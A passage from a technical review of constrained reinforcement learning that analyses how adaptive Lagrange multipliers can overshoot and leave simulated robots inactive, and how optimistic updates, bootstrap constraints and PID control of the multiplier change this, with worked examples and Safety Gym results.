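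In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. The example doesn't involve inaction, but no fixed weighting of the three regions reliably produces this policy. They prove that an agent which keeps updating its multipliers, and always follows the best policy for their current values, meets the requirements over time and comes close to the best reward. But one can't stop the process at some step and keep that step's policy, so they continue updating the multipliers after training, while the agent is in use.

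For our robot, that would mean alternating between reckless driving and standing still, which keeps the average cost at the limit but may not be what the designer intended.

The jump is this sharp because the robot in the example can only move or stay still. If it could also drive a little more carefully for a little less reward, and each further reduction in cost required giving up more reward than the last, the best response would change gradually with λ. Real tasks fall somewhere between this gradual change and the sharp jump.

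*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated two-legged walker that was rewarded for walking but had to keep its height under a limit. Training looked stable when averaged over several runs. Within a single run, however, the walker switched between lying on the ground and walking normally at full height, and the final policy was often one or the other. The paper's own method found a better policy, in which the walker moved forward on its knees.

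### What the convergence theorems prove

The usual guarantees for primal-dual training cover the average over training and provide little assurance about the latest policy. Designers could in principle use the average by storing every past policy and picking one at random for each episode. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory, and that the safety limit then holds only on average over the random choice, so the policy picked may break it badly. Averaging the networks' parameters instead doesn't work, because the resulting network doesn't behave like a random choice between the original networks.

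*ReLOAD* changes the updates so that the latest policy converges. Ordinary training uses the current gradient g_k. The *optimistic* version uses 2g_k − g_(k−1), which extrapolates the latest change one step ahead. Suppose the cost has just dropped from 100 to 60 and the limit is 25. The ordinary rule raises λ because 60 is above the limit. The optimistic rule uses 2 × 60 − 100 = 20, which is below the limit, so it lowers λ.

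Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the latest policy and multiplier converge to a solution if both use optimistic updates and the step size is small enough. They also prove that changing only one of the two updates isn't enough in general, and many methods change only the rule for λ. In one of their tests, a small problem nearly the same as the example above, reward and cost are the same number and the agent may take the rewarded action at most half of the time. The ordinary method circled the solution, while *ReLOAD* reached it. On five harder control tasks, *ReLOAD* ended with a better balance of reward and violations than the other methods, including training with a fixed multiplier set to an estimate of λ\*.

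The proof treats the problem as a choice of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, which makes the problem convex. The problem isn't convex for neural network policies, and Moskovitz and colleagues say the theory for them is missing.

Ding and colleagues prove convergence for methods that update the policy directly, with the same step size for the policy and λ. Their *regularized* method adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and shrinks λ slightly at each update. In the notation used here, the rule for λ becomes

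λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)),

apart from an upper bound, where τ sets the strength of both changes. The latest policy comes within ε of the best reward, and within ε of the limit, after about 1/ε⁶ iterations. Halving the error therefore takes roughly 64 times as long.

The bonus for randomness removes the tie at λ\*, so the best response is unique and changes smoothly with λ. In the example with one active policy and τ = 10, the robot moves in 62% of episodes at λ = 0.9, 50% at λ = 1 and 38% at λ = 1.1. But the bonus helps much less after a large overshoot. The robot moves in fewer than 1% of episodes at λ = 2 and almost never at λ = 15. The method also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, so the policy can't give up any action completely.

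Their second method uses optimistic updates and converges much faster, but the proof requires that the agent can start in any state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. Lu and colleagues note that the speed depends on constants that may be unbounded. Their own newer method needs about 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations and does not require the assumption about starting states. The guarantees cover finite sets of states and a simple class of policies, not deep networks.

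In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, the ordinary method oscillated and its last policy broke the limit. Both of their own methods stayed within the limit, and the optimistic one earned the most reward. PID control, which a later section explains, also hardly oscillated, but it earned far less than it could have. A smooth curve therefore doesn't prove that a policy has found the right balance.

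These theorems show that the cycling isn't inevitable, but they have limited relevance to inaction collapse. The main results assume that the algorithm knows the exact value of every action, including those the policy almost never takes, and a motionless robot lacks that information.

### Recovery, cycles or permanent inaction

After an overshoot, the robot recovers if λ falls below the threshold of some policy it can still find. A loose limit helps because λ then falls faster, as the unwinding times showed. It also helps if the early violations were brief, safe routes exist, and even small movements earn some reward. Safety Gym gives a small reward for any movement towards the goal, so a robot that only twitches still gets some information about which way to go. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, where agents adapt from one episode to the next, the average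 λ peaked early, at less than half the level the agents could tolerate, and then declined slowly.

Cycles occur when the policy still responds to λ but too late or too strongly. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they used the basic update. Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate for λ causes excessive oscillation. A limit in the middle of the possible range also makes cycles more likely, because neither extreme satisfies it exactly. Moskovitz and colleagues found that an existing set of benchmark tasks used extreme limits chosen to avoid oscillation, so good results on those tasks may not carry over to moderate limits.

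A cycle can look harmless on average because, if λ returns to the same value without reaching zero, the violations over the cycle add up to zero and the average cost equals the limit. For example, a robot that alternates between clumsy driving at a cost of 100 and standing still would move in a quarter of the updates and earn an average reward of 1.25.

Permanent inaction is most likely when violations last a long time, the limit is strict, exploration has narrowed, and the first attempts to move again are heavily penalised. The video-game agents of Roy and colleagues that settled on trivial behaviour may be an example. A motionless robot at the end of a run doesn't prove permanent inaction, since training may have stopped in the inactive half of a cycle. The value of λ helps distinguish the two cases. If λ is still above the thresholds of the policies the robot could learn, the penalty is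 enough to explain the inaction. If λ has been close to zero for a long time and the robot still doesn't move, the policy has stopped responding.

When the limit is zero, λ can't fall. Moskovitz and colleagues argue informally that the policy then gives more and more priority to lowering the cost and ignores the reward. They regard such problems as easy because one objective dominates and training doesn't alternate between the two.

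That is true if the only aim is to avoid oscillation. But standing still and driving carefully around every hazard may both have zero cost, in which case only the reward distinguishes them. If λ stays at 20, as in the worked example with d = 0, the usual rescaling gives reward only 1/21 of the weight for the rest of training, and any attempt to find the safe route that incurs a cost raises λ further.

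## What have experiments shown, and when is inaction all the limit allows?

Two experiments by Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft and Mila come close to showing that an adaptive penalty can train an agent to do nothing. The agent failed at its task in both experiments, but it ended up inactive in only one.

The agent had to cross an arena to a green tile. It earned a reward of 1 for arriving and a little more for progress along the way. Up to five rules applied, each limiting the share of time steps the agent could spend on an unwanted behavior. The limit was 1% for standing in lava, exceeding a speed limit and running low on energy, 10% for looking away from a marker, and 40% for being off the ground. When only one rule applied, agents learned within 3 million steps to obey it and still do the task, although some rules, such as the one about lava, made this much harder.

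The agents that settled on trivial behaviour under all five rules had trained for 10 million steps. They may well have moved about, since the rules permit it, but they obeyed every limit and achieved nothing. Their behaviour is close enough to inaction to be relevant here.

The other experiment, with the impossible rule against touching the ground, ended in divergence. Its design resembles a test of windup because it forces a long violation and then makes the rule easy to keep. But the feasible rule applied for only a third as long as the impossible one. Under the basic update, λ could have returned to zero only if the agent had stayed below the new limit by three times the amount it had exceeded the old one. The value estimates had also failed, so the experiment can't show whether a policy with sound estimates would have stayed inactive under the same λ.

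### Normalised multipliers and the bootstrap constraint

Roy and colleagues prevented the divergence by normalising the multipliers with a *softmax*, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each rule k has a parameter z_k, which rises when the agent breaks the rule and falls when it keeps it. The weights on the K rules and on the reward are

λ_k = exp(z_k)/S and λ_0 = exp(a_0)/S, where S = exp(a_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K).

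The number a_0 stands in for the reward. In the test with the impossible rule, the normalised multiplier and the errors in the value estimates stayed bounded.

The five-rule agents had normalised multipliers too, so divergence of this kind doesn't explain their failure, though an oversized penalty still could. The softmax bounds each weight, but the penalty for breaking a rule, in units of reward, is the ratio λ_k/λ_0 = exp(z_k − a_0), which has no upper bound. If a_0 is 0 and there is one rule with z = 5, the rule has 99.3% of the weight and the reward has 0.7%, so one unit of cost cancels 148 units of reward. With five rules at z = 3, the reward has about 1% of the weight.

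Roy and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the task gets hardly any weight until the agent finds a policy that keeps all the rules. Second, as rules accumulate, the policies that keep them all form separate regions, so to improve, an agent has to pass through policies that break some rule. Lower penalties would fix the first problem but might not fix the second, because an agent that leaves its region would still be penalized before it made any gains.

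The remedy was to make success a rule too, by requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. An agent that did nothing useful then broke this rule as badly as possible, so the multiplier for success rose until the agent had a strong reason to pass through the rule-breaking policies between inaction and reaching the goal safely.

Success is a poor teacher at the start, though, since an agent that never reaches the tile can't learn from reaching it. Roy and colleagues therefore also used the success multiplier as a weight on the ordinary reward, which pays for every bit of progress. They call this a *bootstrap constraint*. The reward's weight becomes

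max(λ_0, λ_success),

so the task counts for at least as much as the success rule does, and once that rule is satisfied the reward goes back to its usual weight. Agents improved much faster this way. The method also worked with a different learning algorithm, and in a far larger game world with four rules, where the required success rate was 80% and training took up to 50 million steps.

These results don't establish that the multipliers had overshot. A bootstrap constraint both raises the weight on the task and changes which policies count as acceptable, so it would help with either problem.

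To set a success rule, the designer also needs to know roughly what success rate is possible. If the rule requires 99% success but the safety rules make that impossible, the success rule's multiplier will keep rising and push the agent to break the safety rules.

### When the limit leaves little to earn

A policy that earns little reward can also be the correct solution under a strict limit. The best data on this come from Spoor and colleagues, who compared three ways of setting λ at two limits on each of eight tasks. They also tested 25 fixed multipliers per task. They used ten random seeds for every setting, so they trained 2,480 policies in total, each for 35 million steps.

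The table gives results for three tasks with the same simple robot. In Goal it drives to a series of places, in Button it presses a series of buttons, and in Circle it drives in circles. Each cell shows average reward, with average cost in brackets. "Best fixed λ" is the constant value that looked best in the sweep for that limit, and PID is the alternative update explained in the next section.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed λ | Basic update | PID |
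|---|---|---|---|
| Button, 10 | 0.28 (11.39) | 0.47 (7.78) | 3.83 (15.56) |
| Button, 25 | 3.79 (14.11) | 5.59 (26.73) | 5.41 (24.85) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.80 (8.49) | 6.62 (9.06) | 22.34 (27.47) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.80 (25.48) | 22.83 (25.52) | 24.73 (30.84) |
| Circle, 10 | 43.42 (3.91) | 42.43 (9.61) | 41.30 (4.10) |

The limit may explain the Button robot's reward of 0.47 under the basic update better than an overreacting multiplier does. PID earned eight times as much, but its cost of 15.56 was roughly one and a half times the limit. The fixed multiplier earned even less than the basic update and still slightly exceeded the limit. A constant λ can't wind up, so if the robot earns almost nothing under a well-chosen constant, the limit is the more likely cause.

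The cost under the basic update also suggests that an oversized λ was not holding the robot back. The cost was 7.78, against a limit of 10, and an oversized λ should have kept it far below the limit.

Staying safe is also hard in Button. Ray and colleagues describe moving obstacles, called gremlins, that the robot has to avoid. A robot that stands still may therefore be hit and incur a cost. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits of 50 and 150 for future comparisons on this task, so a limit of 10 is very strict.

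The Goal results show even more clearly that a method can look better because it exceeds the limit. Under a limit of 10, PID's reward of 22.34 is more than three times that of the basic update, but its cost is 27.47. Its reward and cost are almost the same as those of the basic update under a limit of 25. When the limit rose from 10 to 25, the basic update gained about 1 unit of reward for each extra unit of cost.

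PID probably exceeded the limit because its multiplier, λ, rose too slowly. Spoor and colleagues set PID's gains, the numbers that scale its response to a violation, to 0.0001, compared with a step size of 0.035 for the basic update. With one update every 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates. The violation would have had to average about 21 throughout the run for λ to rise from 1 to 4.67, the best fixed value, by the end. The robot was still 17 over the limit when training stopped, so λ may still have been rising.

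It is also unclear which basic update Spoor and colleagues used. Their experiments ran on the OmniSafe library, and the method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which also builds on OmniSafe, updates λ with Adam. If their runs used Adam too, a steady violation of any size raised λ by about 0.035 per update, and λ took around 105 updates to go from 1 to 4.67. Under the plain rule, with a cost of 50 and a limit of 10, it would have taken three. A slower rise makes λ less likely to overshoot, so the absence of collapse in these averages may not carry over to programs that use the plain rule.

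A limit of 10 isn't strict in every task. In Circle, the basic update earned a reward of 42.43 at a cost of 9.61, about as much reward as it earned under a limit of 25. How strict a limit is depends on how much reward the robot has to give up to meet it, and the limit alone doesn't determine that.

Averages can also hide a collapse in a single run, which a designer checking for inaction collapse would want to know about. In Circle under the limit of 25, the basic update's reward averaged 41.80 with a standard deviation of 10.25 over ten runs, while PID's deviation was below 1. Nine runs at about 45 and one at about 11 would produce the basic update's figures, though other mixtures would too.

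### Fixed penalties can mislead as well

Comparing with a fixed λ assumes that training at that λ finds a good policy, which it doesn't always do. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Spoor and colleagues report that, under a cost limit of 25, the best fixed λ averaged a reward of −2,602 at a cost of 0.52, while PID averaged 3,332 at a cost of 18.60. The limit therefore allows far more reward than the fixed-λ result suggests. The fixed runs varied very widely, so a few very poor ones may account for most of the gap.

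In an older, cleaner example, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*) rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle while limiting the time they spent outside a safe strip. With a four-legged robot, a fixed penalty of 1 produced policies that earned a lot of reward but spent a huge amount of time outside the strip. A fixed penalty of 5 produced policies that spent little time outside it but never learned to earn any reward. The paper's own method, CPO, earned reward on the same task while keeping the time outside the strip close to the limit.

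Inaction under one fixed penalty doesn't prove that the limit is tight. A constant penalty applies at full strength from the first update, when the robot still moves clumsily, so the robot may stop moving before it has learned anything. Inaction is convincing evidence only if the sweep includes several penalty values between those that produce reckless policies and those that produce inactive ones, and if no other method finds a better policy within the limit. For Button at a limit of 10, the fixed multiplier and the basic update gave similar results, and the only method that earned more reward broke the limit. That is fairly good evidence of a tight limit, though a method that introduced the penalty gradually might still do better.

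Achiam and colleagues also ran primal-dual training, with the basic update for λ and the same kind of policy updates as CPO. They write that it "frequently suffers from over- or under-correction". It usually ended up within the limit, but its cost deviated from the limit during training. They tried step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 for λ and reported results for 0.01, which did better. They warn that too large a step size makes the method overcorrect after violations and behave too conservatively.

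The researchers started λ at zero by default. For the simplest robot they also tried 1,000, reasoning that training could begin cautiously and lower the penalty later. The robot stayed within the limit, but the large initial λ could substantially reduce its reward.

This is unsurprising given how slowly λ could fall. In the circle task, the limit was 5, so λ could fall by at most 0.05 per update and would have taken at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. At 50,000 simulated steps per update, that is a billion steps. In the other task, the robot collected apples worth 10 each and had to avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. There, λ could fall by only 0.001 per update and would have taken a million updates to reach zero.

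The apple task also shows how λ = 1,000 can make inaction the best choice. Each episode offers two apples, so the most a robot can earn is 20. Leaving out the constant that every policy receives, a robot that collected both apples but touched bombs exactly as often as the limit allows would incur a penalty of 100 and score −80, while one that did nothing would score 0. Even a robot that always collected both apples would beat doing nothing only if it touched fewer than one bomb per 50 episodes.

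This is the most direct evidence that a multiplier far above its proper value can greatly reduce reward for a long time, even when the robot is already safe. But Achiam and colleagues set the multiplier that high themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that early violations would have raised it that far. They also report lower returns rather than robots that stopped moving.

### Low returns in other experiments

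Ray and colleagues tested constrained training on all 18 Safety Gym tasks that have hazards, with three seeds per task. They divided each result by that of an ordinary agent, trained without any limit, on the same task. The basic update combined with the algorithm PPO achieved 24% of the ordinary agent's reward, with 2.6% of its violation. Combined with TRPO, it achieved 33% of the reward, with 1.8% of the violation.

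Losing three quarters of the reward may have been overcaution in some tasks, but the figures aren't enough to tell, because the measure of violation counts every cost below the limit as zero. Under a limit of 25, a robot with a cost of 24 gets the same violation score as one that never moves. An average reward of 24% could come from robots that all drove carefully, or from a mixture of competent drivers and motionless ones.

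CPO kept 78% of the reward in the same tests, but also 59% of the violation, so its result doesn't show that the robots could have earned more within the limit. Ray and colleagues were surprised by how poorly it did, and Achiam co-wrote both their paper and the one that introduced CPO. CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier can't build up from past violations, but CPO can still make the current penalty too strong or too weak.

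*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy in which agents act on what they see in images, is more informative. PPO with the basic update stayed close to the cost limits but often earned the lowest reward of all the methods. PPO with PID control met the limits consistently and usually outperformed the others. Unlike in the Button task, its higher reward didn't come from breaking the limit, so the limit alone can't explain the basic update's poor results. Still, agents using the basic update had costs near the limit, and *HASARD* reports that constantly adjusting λ caused fluctuations that kept them from meeting it consistently. That seems more like a policy that never settles than one that has stopped acting. The basic update's reward also fell when the limit was tightened, as one would expect of any method.

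*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two runs that came closer to inaction, and early violations aren't needed to explain either. It combined a basic adaptive multiplier with SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. On the Goal task with a limit of 25, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the reward to about zero. The policy did not collapse at the lower rate, and the limit was the same in both cases, so the limit can't have caused the collapse.

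According to the two-timescale argument, a policy that updates faster should follow λ more closely and make overshoot less likely, so the failure must have had another cause. The policy may have changed too fast for the networks that predicted its reward and cost to keep up.

The other collapse began in the network that predicts cost. The cost counts time steps in hazards, so it can't be negative, and in this setting the prediction should have stayed between 0 and 100. Without a floor at zero, the prediction fell to about −800, and the reward collapsed. The policy minimises λ times the predicted cost, so with λ = 1, a prediction of −800 acts as a bonus of 800 units of reward for whatever action the network has misjudged. A plot of the robot's reward could look just like inaction collapse, although the robot would be seeking a bonus rather than avoiding a penalty. The remedy in *Reachability-Aware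 Diffusion Policy Optimization* was to stop the prediction from going below zero.

### How to tell the causes apart

When a robot earns no reward, its designer can start by checking two curves that most programs already record, the cost and the penalty multiplier λ. If the cost sits just under the limit while λ holds steady, the robot is using nearly all the cost it is allowed, and there may be little reward to gain without a looser limit. If the cost is far below the limit while λ stays high, λ has overshot and hasn't come down yet. If both are near zero, the penalty is gone but the policy hasn't changed in response.

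λ is always high for a while after an overshoot, even in runs that recover, so the pattern is meaningful only if it lasts longer than the unwinding time. The test is useless when the limit is zero, because λ can't fall and a large value therefore doesn't distinguish a robot that has found the only safe behaviour from one that has missed a better one.

The next step is to train with a range of fixed multipliers under the same training budget. The designer records each run's reward and cost, then looks at the runs within the limit. If one of them earns much more than the adaptive run did, the limit isn't the cause of the adaptive run's low reward. If none does, the limit probably is the cause, subject to the doubts about fixed penalties above. The full sweep by Spoor and colleagues used 250 runs per task at about 23 processor core-hours each, or about 5,750 core-hours per task. Five or six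 values around the suspect λ, with several seeds each, would be enough for a first look.

A third test resumes training from the collapsed policy. The designer copies the policy and trains it with λ set to zero, or to the best value from the sweep. The designer must also clear any memory in the optimiser or controller that updates λ, or it may push λ straight back up. A second copy continues with the old λ, to show what would have happened without the change, and another policy trains from random weights at the new λ.

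If the first copy recovers and the second doesn't, the large λ was keeping the robot inactive. If only the fresh policy learns the task, the old one could no longer explore, and lowering λ sooner might have prevented this. If a copy recovers and then collapses again, the update may be too aggressive for this task, or the robot's first clumsy attempts may be too unsafe.

| Cost | λ | What happens after the reset | Likely cause |
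|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the limit | Steady | λ climbs back to its old value | The limit is tight |
| Far below the limit | High | The robot starts to earn reward | λ overshot |
| Far below the limit | Near zero | Only a fresh policy learns | Exploration has died out |
| Erratic | Growing without end, with huge errors in value estimates | Nothing improves until the value networks restart too | Divergence |

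The success rule of Roy and colleagues can also help test whether any policy can do the task within every limit. If training with the rule produces such a policy, then one exists, even if earlier runs suggested otherwise. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because training may again have missed a policy that exists.

By these standards, the Button runs at a limit of 10 belong in the first row. The robots that started at λ = 1,000 resemble the second, though nobody reset their multiplier to check. The five-rule agents could fit the second or the third row. To tell which, we would need curves showing the ratio of each rule's weight to the reward's weight, and a restart with the weights reset would also help.

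### Are early violations to blame?

Zhang and colleagues (2022), Bohez and colleagues, and Roy and colleagues all describe how early violations could inflate λ. But they each use this to justify a design choice meant mainly to prevent unstable learning.

Other experiments show different reasons why a multiplier can overreact or a robot can become too cautious. In preliminary tests, Roy and colleagues found significant overshoot when they updated λ very often from a large store of past experience. Much of that experience came from older versions of the policy, so λ was responding to violations the agent no longer committed. They settled on updating λ once every 2,000 steps, using only the latest 2,000 steps of experience.

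Violations can also come late. The four-legged robot that Achiam and colleagues trained by the primal-dual method stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then its cost rose sharply. λ was too low because a low value had been enough while the robot was slower. They argue that starting λ at a large value wouldn't reliably prevent this, since λ could fall before the robot learned to run.

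Some newer methods replace the single multiplier with a network that sets a separate multiplier for each situation. Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a network may wrongly extend a high penalty from a hazard to the safe ground around it. A robot could then avoid useful routes on which it has never broken a rule.

None of the experiments described here varied the early violations while keeping the task, the limit and the later training the same. Roy and colleagues' experiment with an impossible rule comes closest, but it changed the limit halfway through and ended in divergence. Starting λ at 1,000 isolates the effect of a large multiplier but leaves out the early violations that are supposed to make the multiplier large.

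The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher would train a robot by the basic update, save everything when its cost first reaches the limit, and continue from that point twice, once with the λ that has built up and once with λ set to the best value from a sweep. The two copies would start with the same policy, value estimates and limit, and would differ only in λ. If the robot with the inherited λ stopped moving and the other went on to earn reward within the limit, early violations would be the cause. With ten seeds for each copy, and at the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues needed, this would take at most about 460 core-hours beyond the original training runs and the sweep, compared with about 57,000 for their whole study.

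## What does PID control of the multiplier change?

Under the basic update, λ is a running total of past violations, so it can fall only as fast as that total does. Stooke and colleagues keep the running total and add two terms, so that λ also depends on how far the cost currently is from the limit and how fast the cost is rising. This is PID control, a widely used technique in control engineering named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

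At each update the program measures the average cost J_C and computes

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

J_prev is the cost at the previous update. Both J_prev and the running total I start at 0. The designer picks the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D, which set how strongly λ responds to the current violation, the accumulated violations and a rise in cost. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the basic update with K_I in place of η.

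The floor under I keeps a long safe stretch from offsetting later violations, just as the floor under λ did in the basic update. But λ now has a separate floor, so it can be zero while I is still large. Because of the floor in the second line, the derivative term adds to the penalty when the cost rises and has no effect when the cost falls.

The integral term is still necessary. Suppose λ\* is 1 and the designer uses only a proportional term with K_P = 1. Then λ can equal 1 only while the cost is 26, so the robot would have to exceed its limit of 25 permanently. The integral term's running total removes this error because it keeps growing until the violation is gone.

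### The worked example with a proportional term

The earlier robot has a cost of 100 for 20 updates and a limit of 25. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 1 and K_D = 0, the proportional term is 75 throughout the violation, so λ is 75.75 after the first update and 90 after the twentieth, compared with 0.75 and 15 under the basic update.

When the cost drops to 0, the proportional term becomes −25. The running total falls from 1,500 to 1,475 and contributes 14.75. The sum is negative, so λ goes from 90 to 0 in one update. The basic update rule would have taken 60 updates.

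However, the total of 1,475 remains, so if the cost now returns to the limit, the proportional term vanishes and λ returns to nearly 15. At that penalty, a skilled policy with a reward of 25 and a cost of 25 still scores far worse than standing still, although it breaks no limit. The proportional term shortens the overreaction, but it doesn't lower the peak or erase the accumulated total.

Even so, PID control gives a robot that has stopped moving a much better chance to start again. λ stays at zero as long as the average cost is below about 10. Suppose the robot stands still in 90% of episodes and drives clumsily in the other 10%, at a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, λ is zero, and each clumsy attempt scores its full reward of 5. Under the basic update, λ would be about 14.6 and the same attempt would score −1,455. So the proportional term can remove the penalty that keeps a robot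 inactive, if the robot still tries something now and then.

If the robot can mix skilled driving with standing still, it gains from driving more as long as λ is below 1. Under PI control (proportional and integral terms only), this allows an average cost of about 11 straight away. The running total then shrinks, and the gap between the robot's cost and the limit of 25 closes by about 1% per update. After 57 updates, the robot could use about 17 of its 25 units. The basic update would have kept it still for most of that time, but would by then have let it use all 25. PI control lets the robot start earning reward earlier, but the running total shrinks more slowly because the robot is using most of its 25 units.

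Under strict limits the proportional term does much less. At zero cost, λ reaches zero once K_I·I is no larger than K_P·d. Since I falls by d per update, this happens K_P/K_I updates earlier than under the basic update, whatever the limit. Here that is 100 updates:

| Cost limit d | Peak λ | λ after one update at cost 0 | Updates until λ is 0 | The same under the basic update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
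| 25 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 10 | 108 | 7.9 | 80 | 180 |
| 5 | 114 | 13.95 | 280 | 380 |
| 1 | 118.8 | 18.79 | 1,880 | 1,980 |
| 0 | 120 | 20 | never | never |

Saving 100 of 1,980 updates hardly helps when the limit is 1, and if the limit is zero, the proportional term can't become negative.

The example also assumes that the robot's costs are the same under both rules, which is unfair to PI control because a stronger penalty at the start may end the violation sooner, so that less of it accumulates in the integral term. In a program that divides the objective by 1 + λ, cost has 43% of the weight after the first basic update and passes 90% only after the twelfth. With the proportional term, cost has 99% of the weight from the first update, but this leaves reward with about 1% before the robot has learned anything.

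### Kicks, noise and smoothing

Because J_prev starts at 0, the first measured cost looks like a sudden rise. In the example, ∂ is 100 at the first update, and with K_D = 1 that would add 100 to a λ of about 76. Control engineers call this kind of jump a derivative kick. It disappears at the next update if the cost stays the same, and setting J_prev to the first measured cost avoids it.

A similar jump can occur when a motionless robot starts to move. Suppose I has returned to 0 and the cost goes from 0 to 20 in one update. The robot is within its limit, so the proportional term is −5, but with K_D = 1 the derivative term is 20 and λ jumps to 15. If the cost instead rises by 1 per update, λ stays at zero until the cost is close to the limit. Stooke and colleagues want this braking effect because it gives people monitoring a system more time to react. But a large K_D could make it harder for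 a motionless robot to start moving again.

A large K_P also makes λ more sensitive to random errors in the measured cost. With a limit of 1, an unlucky batch with an average cost of 50 raised λ by 0.49 under the basic update. With K_P = 1, it raises λ by more than 49, though only for one update.

Real programs therefore smooth the signals. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, the proportional term used a moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each update. The derivative term was also smoothed, and it compared costs 15 updates apart. If the moving average starts at zero, λ in the worked example peaks at 63 instead of 90 and takes 29 updates instead of one to reach zero, which is still about half as many as the basic update needs. They also divided costs by 10, so a K_P of 1 has a weaker effect in their experiments than in the example.

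### Why the proportional term damps oscillations

Platt and Barr's equation of a mass on a spring shows what the two new terms do to training as a whole. If λ changes at the rate ηg + βg′, where β is the strength of the proportional term, the equation becomes

θ″ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)θ′ + ηg∇g = 0.

The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ acts only along the direction in which the cost changes fastest, and it can't be negative in any direction. The proportional term therefore adds friction exactly where the cost oscillates. In the one-parameter case the violation follows

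g″ + (h + βa²)g′ + ηa²g = 0.

With h = 0.1, a = 1 and η = 1, each swing was 73% as large as the one a full cycle earlier. Setting β = 1 reduces this to under 2%, and at β = 1.9 or above the cost no longer oscillates. The method also works when h = 0, where the cost oscillates forever under the basic update.

PID control does not change the solution. Once training converges, g and its rate of change are both zero, so the new term is zero and the running total alone keeps λ at λ\*.

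The derivative term acts more like extra mass than like friction. If the cost is linear in θ and the term has strength γ, the coefficient of g″ grows from 1 to 1 + γa², which slows the dynamics. If the cost is nonlinear, the term also responds to its curvature. This lets the term act ahead of time, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. Their analysis covers the version without floors.

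### What happened in Safety Gym

In DoggoButton1, where a four-legged robot presses buttons, Stooke and colleagues trained with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The cost oscillated with K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, but it settled with K_P = 1, and reward stayed good.

The earlier results on step sizes came from DoggoGoal2, in which the same robot walks to goals among denser hazards. Small step sizes let the cost oscillate, and large ones reduced the reward. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, while reward stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. Both were therefore acceptable over a wide range of K_I.

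The robot lost reward at high K_I because λ swung up and down, as described earlier for K_I = 0.1. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady, and the robot could improve its reward at every update. Losing reward to these swings is different from inaction collapse, because λ came down again after each rise.

Stooke and colleagues added up the violations over all of training. In four tasks with three kinds of robot, the proportional term lowered this total for every K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term responded so quickly that the proportional term made little difference. Each result was an average of four runs.

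The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1, with and without a proportional term. When the cost limit was raised partway through training in two simpler tasks, in one case from 10 to 35, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit.

These experiments are good evidence that PI control reduces oscillation and makes K_I easier to choose. They provide less evidence about inaction, because Stooke and colleagues didn't report how many runs ended with a motionless robot, and their basic runs mostly failed by repeatedly breaking the limit.

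### Making the gains independent of the reward scale

PID control doesn't remove the dependence on reward size: when larger rewards raise λ\*, all three gains have to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues solve this separately, by changing what λ means. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows the gradient

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖.

The ratio β, which is unrelated to the strength of the proportional term above, scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. The two then have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 15 times the weight of reward at λ = 15, whatever the units. This tends to bring λ\* close to 1, which makes 1 a natural starting value. The rescaling also produced the near-identical training runs at three reward scales mentioned earlier.

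The rescaling might offer some protection against inaction. The penalty per unit of cost is now λβ instead of λ, and β is small when the reward gradient is small compared with the cost gradient. An untrained robot that earns little reward would therefore receive a lower penalty than without the rescaling. But β does not limit λ, and it is meaningless when a robot stands perfectly still, because both gradients are then zero apart from noise.

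### When should λ fall while the limit is still broken?

Sohrabi and colleagues study PI control as a general method for constrained problems, without a derivative term. Their version, νPI (after the Greek letter nu), smooths the violation e_t before it enters the proportional term. In the notation used here,

ξ_t = νξ_(t−1) + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + K_I e_t + K_P(ξ_t − ξ_(t−1)).

With ν = 0 there is no smoothing, and the proportional part of the change is K_P times the change in the violation. If the violation grows, λ rises faster than under the basic update. If it shrinks slightly, λ rises more slowly. If it shrinks enough, λ falls, even though the cost is still above the limit. The turning point is at

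e_t = e_(t−1)·K_P/(K_P + K_I).

With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, λ falls if the violation shrinks by more than about 1% in one update.

In the earlier example of a gradual improvement, the basic update kept raising λ, from 15 to about 26, until the robot's cost fell to the limit of 25. Under PI control, λ starts at 90 and falls from the first improvement onwards. At the limit the proportional term is zero, so for the same history of costs both rules give the same λ of about 26. PI control then lowers λ faster. When the cost is one unit below the limit, PI control has taken another 1 off λ, while the basic update has taken off 0.01.

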